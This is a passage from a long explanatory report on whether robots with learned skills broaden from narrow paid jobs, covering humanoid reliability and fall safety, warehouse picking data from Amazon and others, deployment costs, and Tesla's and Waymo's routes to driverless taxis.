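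Battery life looks like a smaller problem for a robot that works near a charger. By Agility's figures, Digit 5 could work almost 22 hours a day. Agility is aiming for more than 20 (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). But this is a target, and it leaves no time for repairs.

### Faults that take time to appear

Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a few robots that had been at customers' sites for a while began to fall over when they crouched, because one leg stopped working. The leg worked again once the robot stood up. The fault puzzled the company until engineers found a circuit board in the leg that had been flexing over time. Crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The problem appeared only after thousands of steps.

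A simulator would probably have missed both this fault and the cardboard sheets that stuck together. A short laboratory trial would have missed this fault too, even with a thousand robots. A large fleet can find rare random mistakes within hours, but a part that wears out after 5,000 hours won't fail until one machine has run that long. At 20 hours a day, that takes 250 days, no matter how many robots the company has.

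This is a good argument for the small-step strategy, because a company that puts robots to work now will learn about wear and tear years before one that waits. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, and Digit 5 has redesigned legs meant to withstand repeated lifting better. Customers also change a company's priorities. Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that safety was far from a priority when it was a small research team, and became central once it began to sell robots.

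A company could instead run robots on its own premises until they break, but it would have to pay for those hours itself, and its engineers might not think to test the movements that cause trouble. Narrow paid work can also leave problems undiscovered. Years of lifting bins will show which parts of a knee fail, but not how well a hand withstands hot water and grease.

Robots break down in laboratories too. Gu, who worked with five humanoids, writes that failures, scarce spare parts and long repairs constantly held up experiments. Fragile bodies also make the AI harder to train. Gu used reinforcement learning only in simulation, because practising on a real balancing robot would be slow and risky and would wear it out. The resulting policies succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in simulation, but 50 to 75 percent of the time on the three tasks tested on a real robot, with 20 attempts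 at each. Some of that gap came from errors in locating objects, which better software might fix.

### Why legged robots are dangerous

A standing humanoid is tall and has small feet, so its motors must constantly correct its balance, and it falls if they lose power. An emergency stop that cut the power at once could drop the robot on the person who pressed the button. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* (heise online) explains that Digit's stop button keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling.

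Falls become much more dangerous as robots get bigger. The energy that a toppling robot releases is roughly

E = m × g × h,

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. If engineers double every dimension of a robot, its mass rises eightfold and h doubles, so E rises sixteenfold. For example, a 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up releases about 530 joules, while a half-size copy releases about 33. Brooks, who counts mainly the increase in mass, puts the difference at eight times or more. He adds that a humanoid's motors pump a lot of energy into its legs when it is trying to recover its balance, so the legs may be moving fast when it falls. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

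For this reason, Agility has kept its earlier humanoids behind barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. A general-purpose robot also loses much of its usefulness inside an enclosure.

Agility has designed Digit 5 to work without barriers. When its sensors detect someone nearby, it can stop or sit down, and it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. This should prevent many collisions. But a robot needs working legs to sit down safely, so the system offers less protection against a fault like the loose cable.

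The start-up 1X, which plans to put legged robots into homes, has made its robot light and flexible so that a fall does less harm, but it is excluding families with young children from this year's trials. A lighter robot can also usually lift less. Wheels are cheaper than legs and remove most of the danger of falling, because a robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright when the power fails. However, a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or cross rough ground, which is a serious limitation on a building site but a minor one in a warehouse or a single-storey home.

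### Where safety standards stand

No international safety standard yet covers legged robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, says in a notice about a proposed standard that the main standards for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving about, and that the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing the new standard, ISO 25785-1, and a committee was still reviewing a draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which means it would finish in mid-2028. In October, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids would leave their enclosures within 18 months. If both forecasts hold, robots will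 be working beside people before the standard is finished.

The ISO draft applies only to workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. It excludes homes, for which ISO refers readers to other standards. A planned second part will cover how companies fit the robots into particular workplaces.

China is planning its own standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards by 2028. In December 2026, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety standards. Both are proposals to write standards, so manufacturers can't build robots to meet them yet.

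### Body or brain?

Hausman considers intelligence the bottleneck, while Brooks thinks today's robot hands and legs are inadequate. Teleoperation offers a way to test this, because a robot's body is capable of any task that a skilled person can do by controlling it remotely.

Suppose a person controlling a robot completes 90 percent of a set of kitchen jobs, and the same robot working alone completes 50 percent. Better software could then add at least 40 percentage points without changing the robot's body. The remaining 10 points are harder to explain, since the person may have failed because of the body or the controls.

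Teleoperation gives a minimum for what a robot's body can do, because poor controls can greatly reduce what operators achieve with it. In one study that Pei cites, people who controlled a robot hand through camera tracking never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. A better control system in that study produced 17 times as many successful demonstrations as one of the alternatives. Software can also compensate for some mechanical faults. Tendons stretch and rub, which makes fingers hard to control precisely, but a neural network that predicted tendon forces improved fingertip tracking by 50 percent.

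By this test, Hausman's example of a remotely controlled robot cleaning a house supports his view, at least for housework. But a successful demonstration doesn't show that the body could do the job every day. A person also controlled the TWIST robot, but its motors overheated within ten minutes.

A fuller test would have a person operate the robot for a whole shift at a normal working pace, with other people close by. A wheeled robot with pincer grippers would probably come closest to passing, and its intelligence probably limits it more than its body does. For a full-size legged humanoid with human-like hands, the body could hold back deployment even if the AI were good enough.

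## What robots in paid use do, and whether their work has broadened

Since about 2018, warehouses have been able to buy robots that learned to grasp. This gives several years of evidence on two claims behind the small-step strategy: that customers will pay for robots that still make mistakes, and that each job makes the next kind of job easier to add. Customers have bought such robots for some jobs, but there is much less evidence that one job has made another easier to add.

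### Warehouse picking from 2015 to 2022

In 2015, a research robot that had practised grasping for 700 hours succeeded 80 percent of the time. Over the next few years, companies raised the success rate to about 99 percent. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, about 40 percent of failed picks needed a person to step in. The arms were often unsafe to approach, so someone had to stop the line, fix the problem and restart the line, which took about six minutes on average.

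Suppose a robot makes 400 picks per hour of running time. At 80 percent success, it fails 80 times, and 32 of those failures need a person. The stoppages total more than three hours for every hour of running time. At 99 percent, the robot loses about ten minutes per running hour, and at 99.99 percent, about six seconds. Some companies achieved that last improvement, a hundredfold cut in failures, but unfamiliar items kept pushing the success rate back down. A few tried to avoid surprises by copying the customer's site in their own laboratory, with the same catalogue of items, and installing fixed lighting at the warehouse.

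Fitting an arm and its enclosure into a warehouse line cost $90,000 to $180,000. The robot also had to exchange data with the software that tracks the warehouse's stock. Because a failed update to that software could cost tens of millions of dollars, many companies avoided updating it and used a program that imitated a person clicking buttons on a screen. Installers chose the easiest locations, such as a gap between two horizontal conveyors, where they could finish within four weeks. They avoided walls of compartments because most of the robots had learned to pick from flat surfaces.

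Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 11 robots did the work of nine people in online retail, while ten did the work of 23 in parcel sorting. When the researchers asked companies why they hadn't started with parcels, one answer was essentially that they had realised too late. Many companies started with the harder job, and some ran out of time to correct the mistake. This counts against McCormick and Beard's argument that the market puts a robot company's jobs into a sensible order for learning.

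### Amazon's arms

Amazon has more than a million robots. But according to 虎嗅网, Scott Dresser, a vice-president of its robotics business, said in October 2026 that only a few thousand of them were arms that handle goods. Most of the others move things around, for example by carrying whole shelving units to workers. The shelf-carrying robots use technology Amazon acquired when it bought the company Kiva in 2012, and they don't have to grasp anything.

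One of the arms, Robin, uses suction to lift packages off a conveyor. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes how Robin ranks possible grasps by their predicted chance of success. Amazon trained the predictor on records of Robin's work, then compared it with the best hand-written method over about 1.16 million picks with each. The predictor raised the success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent, eliminating nearly a fifth of the failures.

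Vulcan does a harder job. It works with fabric shelving units about 2.5 metres tall. According to *Vulcan Pick*, a typical compartment holds two to eight items behind elastic bands. Amazon built separate tools for putting items in and taking them out.

*Stow* (2025) reports what happened in 100,000 attempts to put items in, all checked by human observers.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
| --- | --- |
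| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
| Item not stored, but still in the gripper for another try | 9.3% |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Item damaged | 0.24% |
| Other problems, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

Amazon's robots stored 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people on the same floor stored 243. At that speed, each robot dropped roughly ten items an hour. The robots succeeded 91 percent of the time when there was already space, but only 67 percent of the time when they first had to push other items aside. People are slow at the highest and lowest compartments because they have to climb or crouch. Amazon estimates that if robots filled only the top rows, its human workers would work 4.5 percent faster overall and no longer need step ladders.

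Taking items out was less reliable. From January to March 2025, Amazon's software sent the robots 6,561 requests that it had already classified as suitable. The robots attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, or 91 percent of attempts but only 71 percent of requests, because the robot often couldn't move the elastic band or find a safe way to reach the item. When this happened, another robot had to carry the whole shelving unit to a person. This avoids a six-minute stoppage, but the extra trips can cause congestion.

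These figures are well below the reliability of over 99 percent that roboticists gave Epoch AI for warehouse robots. They are more than a year old, from when Vulcan was still officially in a test phase. When an attempt leaves the item in the gripper, the robot loses just under 20 seconds on average and can try the item again later. But one stowing attempt in 20 ended with a dropped item, damage or some other problem, so the figure of over 99 percent probably reflects easier work or a looser definition of success.

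Amazon says that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the products it sells. Its earlier picking robots could handle about the same share. There may still have been progress, since a crowded compartment is harder to work in than an open bin. When a company moves its robots to a harder job, the share of items they can handle may stay the same for years.

In May 2025, Fortune reported that Vulcan was working at one site each in Spokane and Hamburg, and that Amazon planned more in 2026 (Hogg, 2025). Dresser now expects wider use in 2027. Amazon also expects to more than double its total number of robot arms in 2026, so Vulcan's slow spread isn't due to a general loss of interest in them.

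### Boxes, towels and medicine

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads cardboard boxes from shipping containers, including at warehouses of the clothing company Gap. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $300,000 to $500,000 and says it seems to work faster than a person. Stretch is on general sale, which makes it one of the clearest examples of an autonomous robot doing paid work. An employee has to bring it to the right container, and then it works alone.

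Dyna's napkin-folding robot ran for 24 hours in 2025. The company has since moved into laundries, where its robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months. Two or three robots could have folded that many at the napkin robot's rate of about 850 napkins a day. The total is good evidence that the robots can keep working for a long time, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded or how much human help they had.

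Galbot's pharmacy robot took 40 seconds per box in May 2026, so it could deliver at most 90 boxes an hour. The newer installations are twice as fast and could deliver at most 180. That is still slower than Vulcan's stowing rate, but it may be enough for a pharmacy that fills orders overnight.

Brightpick, which sells picking robots to warehouses, claims a success rate of over 99.7 percent in *Our Multimodal AI Picking Stack*. The robot tries each pick up to three times. If it still fails, a remote operator guides it through the pick, or the bin goes to a person at a workstation. This backup may matter as much to customers as the success rate, because the early picking companies struggled mainly with how long each failure took to fix.

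### Humanoids in warehouses and factories

Most humanoid robots at work in 2026 move things from one place to another. The table also includes some factory robots that developers market alongside humanoids.

| Robot | Job | Status | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agility's Digit | Carrying bins | At customers' sites | Company's robots had logged over 65,000 hours by September 2026 |
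| CATL's humanoids | Plugging connectors into battery packs | In its own factory | 99% success at human speed |
| Figure's humanoid at BMW | Moving parts from containers to trolleys | Trial | Slower than workers |
| Apptronik's humanoid at Mercedes | Sorting and handling parts | Trial | |
| Aitu's sewing-factory robot | Separating pieces of fabric | Trials at garment makers | 97% success with one product and fabric |
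| PIABOT's G2 | Electronics factory task | Trial | 2,283 tasks in eight hours with no errors |
| PIABOT's G2 | Threading holes in seat-belt parts | In use on a production line | As little as 12.9 seconds per part, against 18 for a worker |

Digit's hours equal about 32 years of full-time work by one person. That is a lot of experience for a humanoid, but the staff of a medium-sized warehouse accumulate as much in a few months. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes Digit working at Amazon in areas partly separated from people. It counts about 50 companies developing humanoids, fewer than ten of which had reached large pilots or early commercial use.

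Aitu and PIABOT reported their own results, which People's Daily published in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The G2's faultless day is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because a robot that failed once in about 760 tasks would average three errors in a shift of that length but still have about a 5 percent chance of making none. Aitu's robots load sewing machines, position pockets and pick up cut pieces. Lou Lingtong, the general manager, says they can do individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production process without people.

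BMW's logistics chief, Ulrich Wieland, says the Figure robot is still slower than people but improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Ben Armstrong of MIT is more sceptical. He thinks humanoids can be an extremely expensive way to do work that is cheap to automate, because simpler machines can do many repetitive factory jobs. General Motors is testing robotic arms with hands but no legs.

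The largest plan, by Hexagon Robotics and the parts maker Schaeffler, could grow to 1,000 robots and would test the small-step strategy quite directly. Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, Aeon, carries spoilers between production lines at BMW. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, says such a fleet makes sense only if each robot can do several jobs and move to wherever the factory is short of workers. So far it is only a plan, but if Hexagon reaches that scale with robots that switch jobs, it will be strong evidence of broadening.

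### How long a new job takes to set up

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), an unusually frank account from Siemens, describes adapting Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model to one new job at the company's factory in Erlangen. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, put it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, and press it flat enough for the box to close.

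1. They built a copy of the workstation in a laboratory and recorded about 900 demonstrations while they worked out a method that the robot could follow. People usually shake the bag so that its contents settle. The team gave this up, partly because the model had no memory and struggled with repeated motions. The robot instead held the bag up and let gravity do some of the work.
2. They then had about two weeks in the factory. They added lights and fixed the box and the bin in place.
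3. They started with a few neatly arranged bags and made the task harder in stages. The model had to succeed at least 70 percent of the time before they moved on.
4. They also recorded 242 demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes. In total, they collected 2,535 demonstrations in the factory, or about ten hours of data.

The final success rate was lower than the team had hoped. The breakdown of failures is consistent with 13 failures in each of two 30-bag tests, which would mean a success rate of about 57 percent. In 65 percent of the failures, some of the contents ended up on top of the product. The team traced many failures to cameras that couldn't see the bag properly.

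A model with broad training still needed weeks of engineering for one job, and the engineers also had to adapt the workplace to the robot. The experiment used a 2025 model. Newer models that learn from a single demonstration might need much less data, but the cameras would give them the same poor view of the bag. Better camera positions might have helped more than another ten hours of demonstrations.

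Set-up times for other robots vary widely, partly because companies mean different things by a new job.

| What was new | Time or data needed |
| --- | --- |
| A new item for Galbot's pharmacy robot | Five minutes of training |
| A new site for an inspection robot that walks on four legs | One to three weeks |
| A repeat of an existing AgiBot factory job | One to two weeks in some cases, down from three or four months for early installations |
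| A new site for an early warehouse picking robot | Up to four weeks, after months of decisions by the customer |
| The Siemens packing job | Two weeks on site, after laboratory work, with disappointing results |

Set-up is quickest when the robot has already been trained on the job and only the object or place is new. At a trade show in March 2026, the start-up Generalist had a robot take a phone out of its box and put it back. Understanding AI reports that the company said it had prepared for only a few days and hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Roboticists were impressed, because even a change of lighting used to make many demonstrations fail. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers the problem of new surroundings basically solved for his company. He is less confident about variations in the task, such as closing a backpack that has buckles when the robot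 was trained on zips.

None of these figures confirms the small-step strategy's prediction that a single company will need less data for each new kind of job. AgiBot's figures come closest, but they compare copies of the same job.

### Homes

Homes would be a much harder test of breadth than factories, but there is little paid work in them to examine. In late summer 2026, a couple of companies planned to put robots into homes by the end of the year. One of them, 1X, described its programme as a test. Understanding AI expected these deployments to be small and some of them to rely heavily on teleoperation. Even if the robots arrived on schedule, they would have been in homes for only a few months by December 2026, too short a time to learn much about reliability. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in September in homes it had rented, so no household was paying for the work.

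The amount of teleoperation will largely determine what these companies are selling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a home robot works two hours a day and a remote operator costs $15 an hour. If the operator controls the robot the whole time, the labour costs about $900 a month, and the household has in effect hired a cleaner who works through a robot. If the operator steps in only 10 percent of the time and can help other households in between, the cost falls to about $90 a month. Both services might clean the kitchen equally well, so customer satisfaction would not be evidence that the robot works autonomously.

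A remotely operated service could still lead to an autonomous one, since every session produces demonstrations in a real home. But the company would have to keep paying operators until the robot improved. Customers would also have to let a stranger see into their homes, whereas privacy matters less in a warehouse.

Knuhtsen and colleagues expect early home robots to have very restricted jobs, such as doing only the laundry. Owners might run them only when the house is empty. They point out that a single smashed wedding photo could damage a company's reputation, even after the robot had worked well for months.

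### What a working robot costs

According to Understanding AI, the price of a robot has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it. In the one-of-a-kind welding line described earlier, integration costs four to six times as much as the robots, which make up only 14 to 20 percent of the total. Cheaper robots alone therefore lower the total cost less than buyers might expect.

McKinsey estimates that today's humanoid prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 each and thinks the cost must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for them to compete widely with human labour. The cost per hour depends heavily on how long the robot works. If it lasts three years, the purchase alone costs the following:

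| Cost of the robot | 20 hours a day, every day | One eight-hour shift, 250 days a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | $23 an hour | $83 an hour |
| $150,000 | $7 an hour | $25 an hour |
| $50,000 | $2.30 an hour | $8 an hour |

These figures leave out integration, repairs and human help, so the true costs could easily be twice as high. McKinsey reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge. Spending half its time charging doubles a robot's cost per hour of work. A $150,000 robot that works almost continuously could therefore be cheaper per hour than a $50,000 robot that works one shift.

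Many customers rent robots instead of buying them. Colossus, which publishes research for investors, says most robots for places such as warehouses and hospitals are supplied by subscription, with different rates for working and idle time. Renting moves some of the risk to the robot company, because a customer can return a robot that doesn't perform. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a robot rented by the hour can bring in revenue within days.

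Even with that revenue, the robot may not be profitable. The same analysts report that early robots of this kind need constant supervision by a remote operator. Companies typically hire these operators in countries with lower wages, and investors often subsidise the cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues think one operator may eventually supervise ten robots. Until then, a low rental price may mostly reflect these subsidies.

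Independent studies of return on investment are scarce. The estimate that Aitu's garment robot could pay for itself in about 18 months comes from Aitu, which sells the robot. The estimates for early warehouse picking come from analysts, some of whom worked in the industry. Amazon's comparison of robots and people on the same floor is more reliable, but it measures speed, not cost. To judge whether a robot saves money, a buyer needs the total cost of a process before and after the robot arrived, including the cost of the people who help it. A buyer with only the seller's figures should probably assume a longer payback than the seller claims.

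### Has the work broadened?

Robots in paid use have improved at their own jobs, sometimes because they were trained on their own data. Robin made fewer errors after Amazon trained it on its past picks. In a separate test, Vulcan's speed rose from 308 to 326 items an hour after Amazon trained it to predict which stowing attempts would succeed. Weave's folding robots needed half as many interventions after the company included its own data in early training. This is fairly good evidence for a data flywheel within a single job.

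Amazon has also given robots new jobs over the years, from carrying shelves to lifting packages and then to handling single items. Each handling job got its own machine, with its own gripper and software. A company can therefore broaden the work its robots do without any single robot taking on a growing range of jobs.

Some methods carried over from one job to another. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes how Amazon predicted which picks would succeed when handling individual products, as it had with Robin's packages. In a one-week test of about 17,000 picks, the new system showed the potential to reduce wrong picks by 38 percent and drops by 41 percent. Amazon's engineers presumably developed it faster because they had worked on Robin. Data from Robin's packages may also have helped, but the method alone could explain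 the improvement.

The stowing robots show why data from paid work may not help much with other jobs. Their software usually put the largest item that would fit into the smallest suitable space. This was a sensible way to fill shelves, but it made most of the recorded attempts very similar. To get more variety, Amazon had the robots take extra risks or choose an action at random up to 5 percent of the time. Engineers also had to keep collecting new data as they changed the robots' behaviour, because the old data no longer matched it. The amount of useful data therefore grew more slowly than the number of items stowed.

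Differences between machines make this worse. Beard says that when the data comes from a robot unlike the one being trained, a company needs 100 to 1,000 times as much of it. If he is roughly right, a company that builds a new machine for each job will find it hard to reuse its data. Standard Bots avoids part of this problem by making its own arms and using them for many customers. Its robots can feel for the slot in a screw, and Beard says this ability let them take on other jobs that involve driving screws. This is what we would expect if the small-step strategy works, though he doesn't say how much quicker the later jobs were to set up.

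The range of jobs given to a single machine is another sign of breadth. Besides using the G2 on seat-belt parts, PIABOT has put it to work in electronics assembly, parcel sorting, component inspection and production-line loading. Jagdeep Singh of the start-up Rhoda AI told Understanding AI that his company was preparing robots for over 100 uses in factories and warehouses. But an industrial arm from the 1980s could also weld, paint or stack boxes, depending on its program. The G2 would be a step towards a general-purpose robot only if learning one of these jobs made the next one easier to learn, and the list of jobs doesn't show whether it does.

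Dyna's move from napkins to towels added a second job, but one similar to the first. Boston Dynamics' move from handling boxes in containers to handling parts in car factories is a bigger step, but the factory work uses a different robot, Atlas. Digit and Galbot's robot have improved mainly at moving containers and boxes.

Chinese developers also use practice outside paid work to give their robots more variety. People's Daily describes a training centre in Cixi where 40 robots practise on mock-ups of jobs from nine local industries. The centre expects to produce more than 90 hours of useful training a day, or a little over two hours per robot. That is a small amount, but nine industries probably offer more variety than one warehouse, and nobody loses money when a robot fails.

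This is weak evidence for the claim that narrow jobs lead to general ability, and fairly weak evidence against it. The early picking companies had several years to expand into other kinds of work and mostly didn't, but they lacked today's pretrained models. Most of the companies that have those models have had robots in paid use for less than two years. If robots that use learned models are still only folding cloth and moving boxes in 2029, the strategy of starting with narrow jobs will look much less promising.

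### Failures that nobody publishes

Large deployments can measure problems too rare to show up in a laboratory. Vulcan damaged 244 items in 100,000 attempts, so its true damage rate under those conditions was probably between 0.21 and 0.27 percent. A test the size of Figure's, with 420 trials, would have contained about one such accident. *Stow* warns that even a low damage rate can make a robot commercially unviable, so buyers need to know that rate.

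But companies choose which numbers to release. Suppose 40 companies each test a robot 200 times, and every robot has a true success rate of 95 percent. By luck alone, the best result would probably be about 98 percent. If only the company with that result published, readers would think the robots failed less than half as often as they really did. Pei warns of the same bias in research on robot hands and finds little evidence about how reliable the hands are over long periods.

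Companies can also drop products with little publicity. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon said in a note added to the announcement that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology in other projects. Colossus estimates that American companies raised $26 billion in venture funding over a decade to bring robots to new markets, with little progress beyond pilots. Most of those pilots produced no report comparable to the Siemens paper, so outsiders can't tell how many failed because of the robot, the price or the customer's software.

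Repeat orders are useful evidence because robot makers can't select them for publicity as easily as they can select test results. A customer that buys 50 more robots after using ten for a year has already seen the failures and paid for the help the robots needed. Vulcan's use doesn't provide this evidence yet, because Amazon is both the maker and the customer.

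## Self-driving cars and earlier commercial robots as precedents

Robots with learned skills have been in commercial use too briefly to show whether narrow work leads to general ability, but self-driving cars have a longer history. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2015, Tesla switched on automatic steering in its customers' cars. Both companies progressed in small steps. Tesla sold a system that worked on most roads but needed a driver to watch it, while Waymo removed the driver in one small area and then enlarged the area.

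### Promises made in 2015 and 2016

By autumn 2010, Google's cars had completed ten 100-mile routes in California with a person ready to take over. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who led the project, said that his eldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said. Understanding AI reports that in 2016 Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. It also reports that John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted that year that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that owning a car would be going out of fashion by 2025.

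Urmson's forecast came closest. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, about a year after his son reached driving age, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It began letting teenagers in Nashville ride without an adult in September 2026, when his son would have been about 22. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021, and Ford stopped funding its own self-driving company in 2022. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold California permits to test self-driving cars with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

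Self-driving cars took ten years to go from an impressive demonstration to a small public service, and six more to reach their present scale. Optimists correctly predicted that cars could drive themselves, but greatly underestimated how long it would take before most people could use one.

### Tesla's route

Tesla's first system, Autopilot, could steer a car on freeways and keep its distance from the car ahead. In 2016 the company began selling a package called Full Self-Driving, for which it has charged as much as $15,000, and promised that software updates would eventually let the car drive itself. Tesla let a few customers try the system on city streets in 2020 and made it available to every North American buyer of the package by late 2022, though drivers still had to watch the road. Tesla earned money throughout, mostly from cars that people would have bought anyway, and its customers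 have driven billions of miles with the system on.

Autonomy came much later. In June 2025 Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat. More than a year later, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the cars seemed to be running without supervisors. The service's total unsupervised mileage then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and to nearly 2 million by late October.

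On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had surpassed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. If it doesn't, Tesla's cars must have averaged about 1.3 million unsupervised miles a week since late October, more than twice their best week before that. That is possible for a fast-growing service, but the total probably includes some supervised miles.

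Tesla's customers still can't let their own cars drive unsupervised, but the company now plans to allow it in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where the taxis do, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. In October the taxi zones covered small parts of six metropolitan areas, and the taxis mostly stayed off highways. Tesla had only 34 cars for its Houston zone, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*. After ten years of selling driver assistance for use almost anywhere, Tesla removed the driver the same way Waymo did, one small area at a time.

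### Waymo's route

Google tried something like Tesla's route and gave it up. Around 2013 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways and told them to stay alert. Cameras in the cars recorded people putting on make-up, and one person fell asleep. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that this had persuaded the company to work only on cars that need no driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes the same problem in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Supervising a car is monotonous, so drivers lose concentration, and many trust the system too much.

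This choice left Waymo with almost nothing to sell for years. It did not charge passengers until late 2018, and it has depended on billions of dollars from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and from outside investors. After Phoenix, it expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Waymo now usually opens a new city in these steps.

1. The cars drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel.
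2. The specialist leaves, and the cars carry only employees.
3. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
4. Anyone can use the service.
5. The cars move on to harder places, such as freeways and airports, after more driverless testing.

The third step began in Dallas and Houston in February 2026, and the fourth in August. Waymo had opened its first cities one at a time, but by July it was preparing four at once. This is good evidence that work in one place can make the next place easier, as the small-step strategy predicts. But the cars do the same job in each new city, so the expansion gives little evidence about whether one job helps with another.

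The table shows how far each company had got by late 2026.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First public product | Driver assistance, 2015 | Taxi service, 2018 |
| Who paid for development | Mostly car buyers | Mostly Alphabet and other investors |
| Public rides with no supervisor in the car | 2026 | 2020 |
| Metropolitan areas with taxis | 6 in October | 15 in November |
| Driverless miles per week | 558,000 in its best week up to late October | 3.9 million on average from April to June |

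The weekly miles come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In one October week, Tesla's total in Austin alone was 438,000 miles, slightly higher than Waymo's spring average there.

Waymo's growth has also slowed. The company gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, so the number doubled about every five months. eWeek projected a million rides a week by early 2026 if this continued. In November 2026 Waymo was giving just over half a million, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), so the latest doubling took about a year and a half. Forecasts that extend a robot company's early growth could overestimate its later growth in the same way.

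### What the two routes suggest for robots

Waymo removed the driver about six years before Tesla, with fewer than 4,000 cars, even though Tesla had far more cars and recorded miles. This is a warning to companies that expect a large fleet of supervised robots to become autonomous mainly by collecting data. But Tesla may have been slower because it chose a harder technical problem, relying on cameras while Waymo's cars also have laser scanners and detailed maps. Tesla's approach could also be cheaper to expand.

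Both companies mixed the two robot strategies. Tesla resembled a small-step company in one important way, since its customers paid for the cars that collected its data. Waymo, like a giant-leap company, spent a decade on a difficult ability before it had much of a product, but then it gradually expanded its operating domain. A robot company that copied Waymo would make its robot reliable enough to work unsupervised in one kind of building before trying others, while one that copied Tesla would sell a robot meant to work in any home and have people supervise it.

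Even Waymo's cars still need human help. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups of helpers. Customer agents answer passengers who report problems. Other staff send the car instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light during a power cut. Gig workers go out to do physical tasks the car can't, such as closing a door a passenger left open. Because a fleet can share these helpers, Waymo was able to expand before automating every part of a taxi driver's job.

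### Why rare situations kept the problem unfinished

A self-driving car can handle nearly all of its miles before it has met most kinds of rare situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and that a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, so that it meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. Google's cars had driven themselves for about a million miles by mid-2015. On these assumptions, they would have met around 100 unusual situations, nearly all of different kinds. Even if engineers had solved every one, the cars would still have met an unsolved situation about every 11,000 miles.

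At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter each kind of rare situation about once every two and a half weeks. But the company has to make the car safe enough to deploy before it has seen most of these situations, and each new type of road can add more.

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. That same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave it permission to operate across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). After these expansions, Waymo's cars began driving into roadworks.

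| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, and Waymo paused freeway rides |
| June 13 | Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars to change their software |
| July | Freeway rides resumed |
| November 5 | Three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame |
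| November 6 | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
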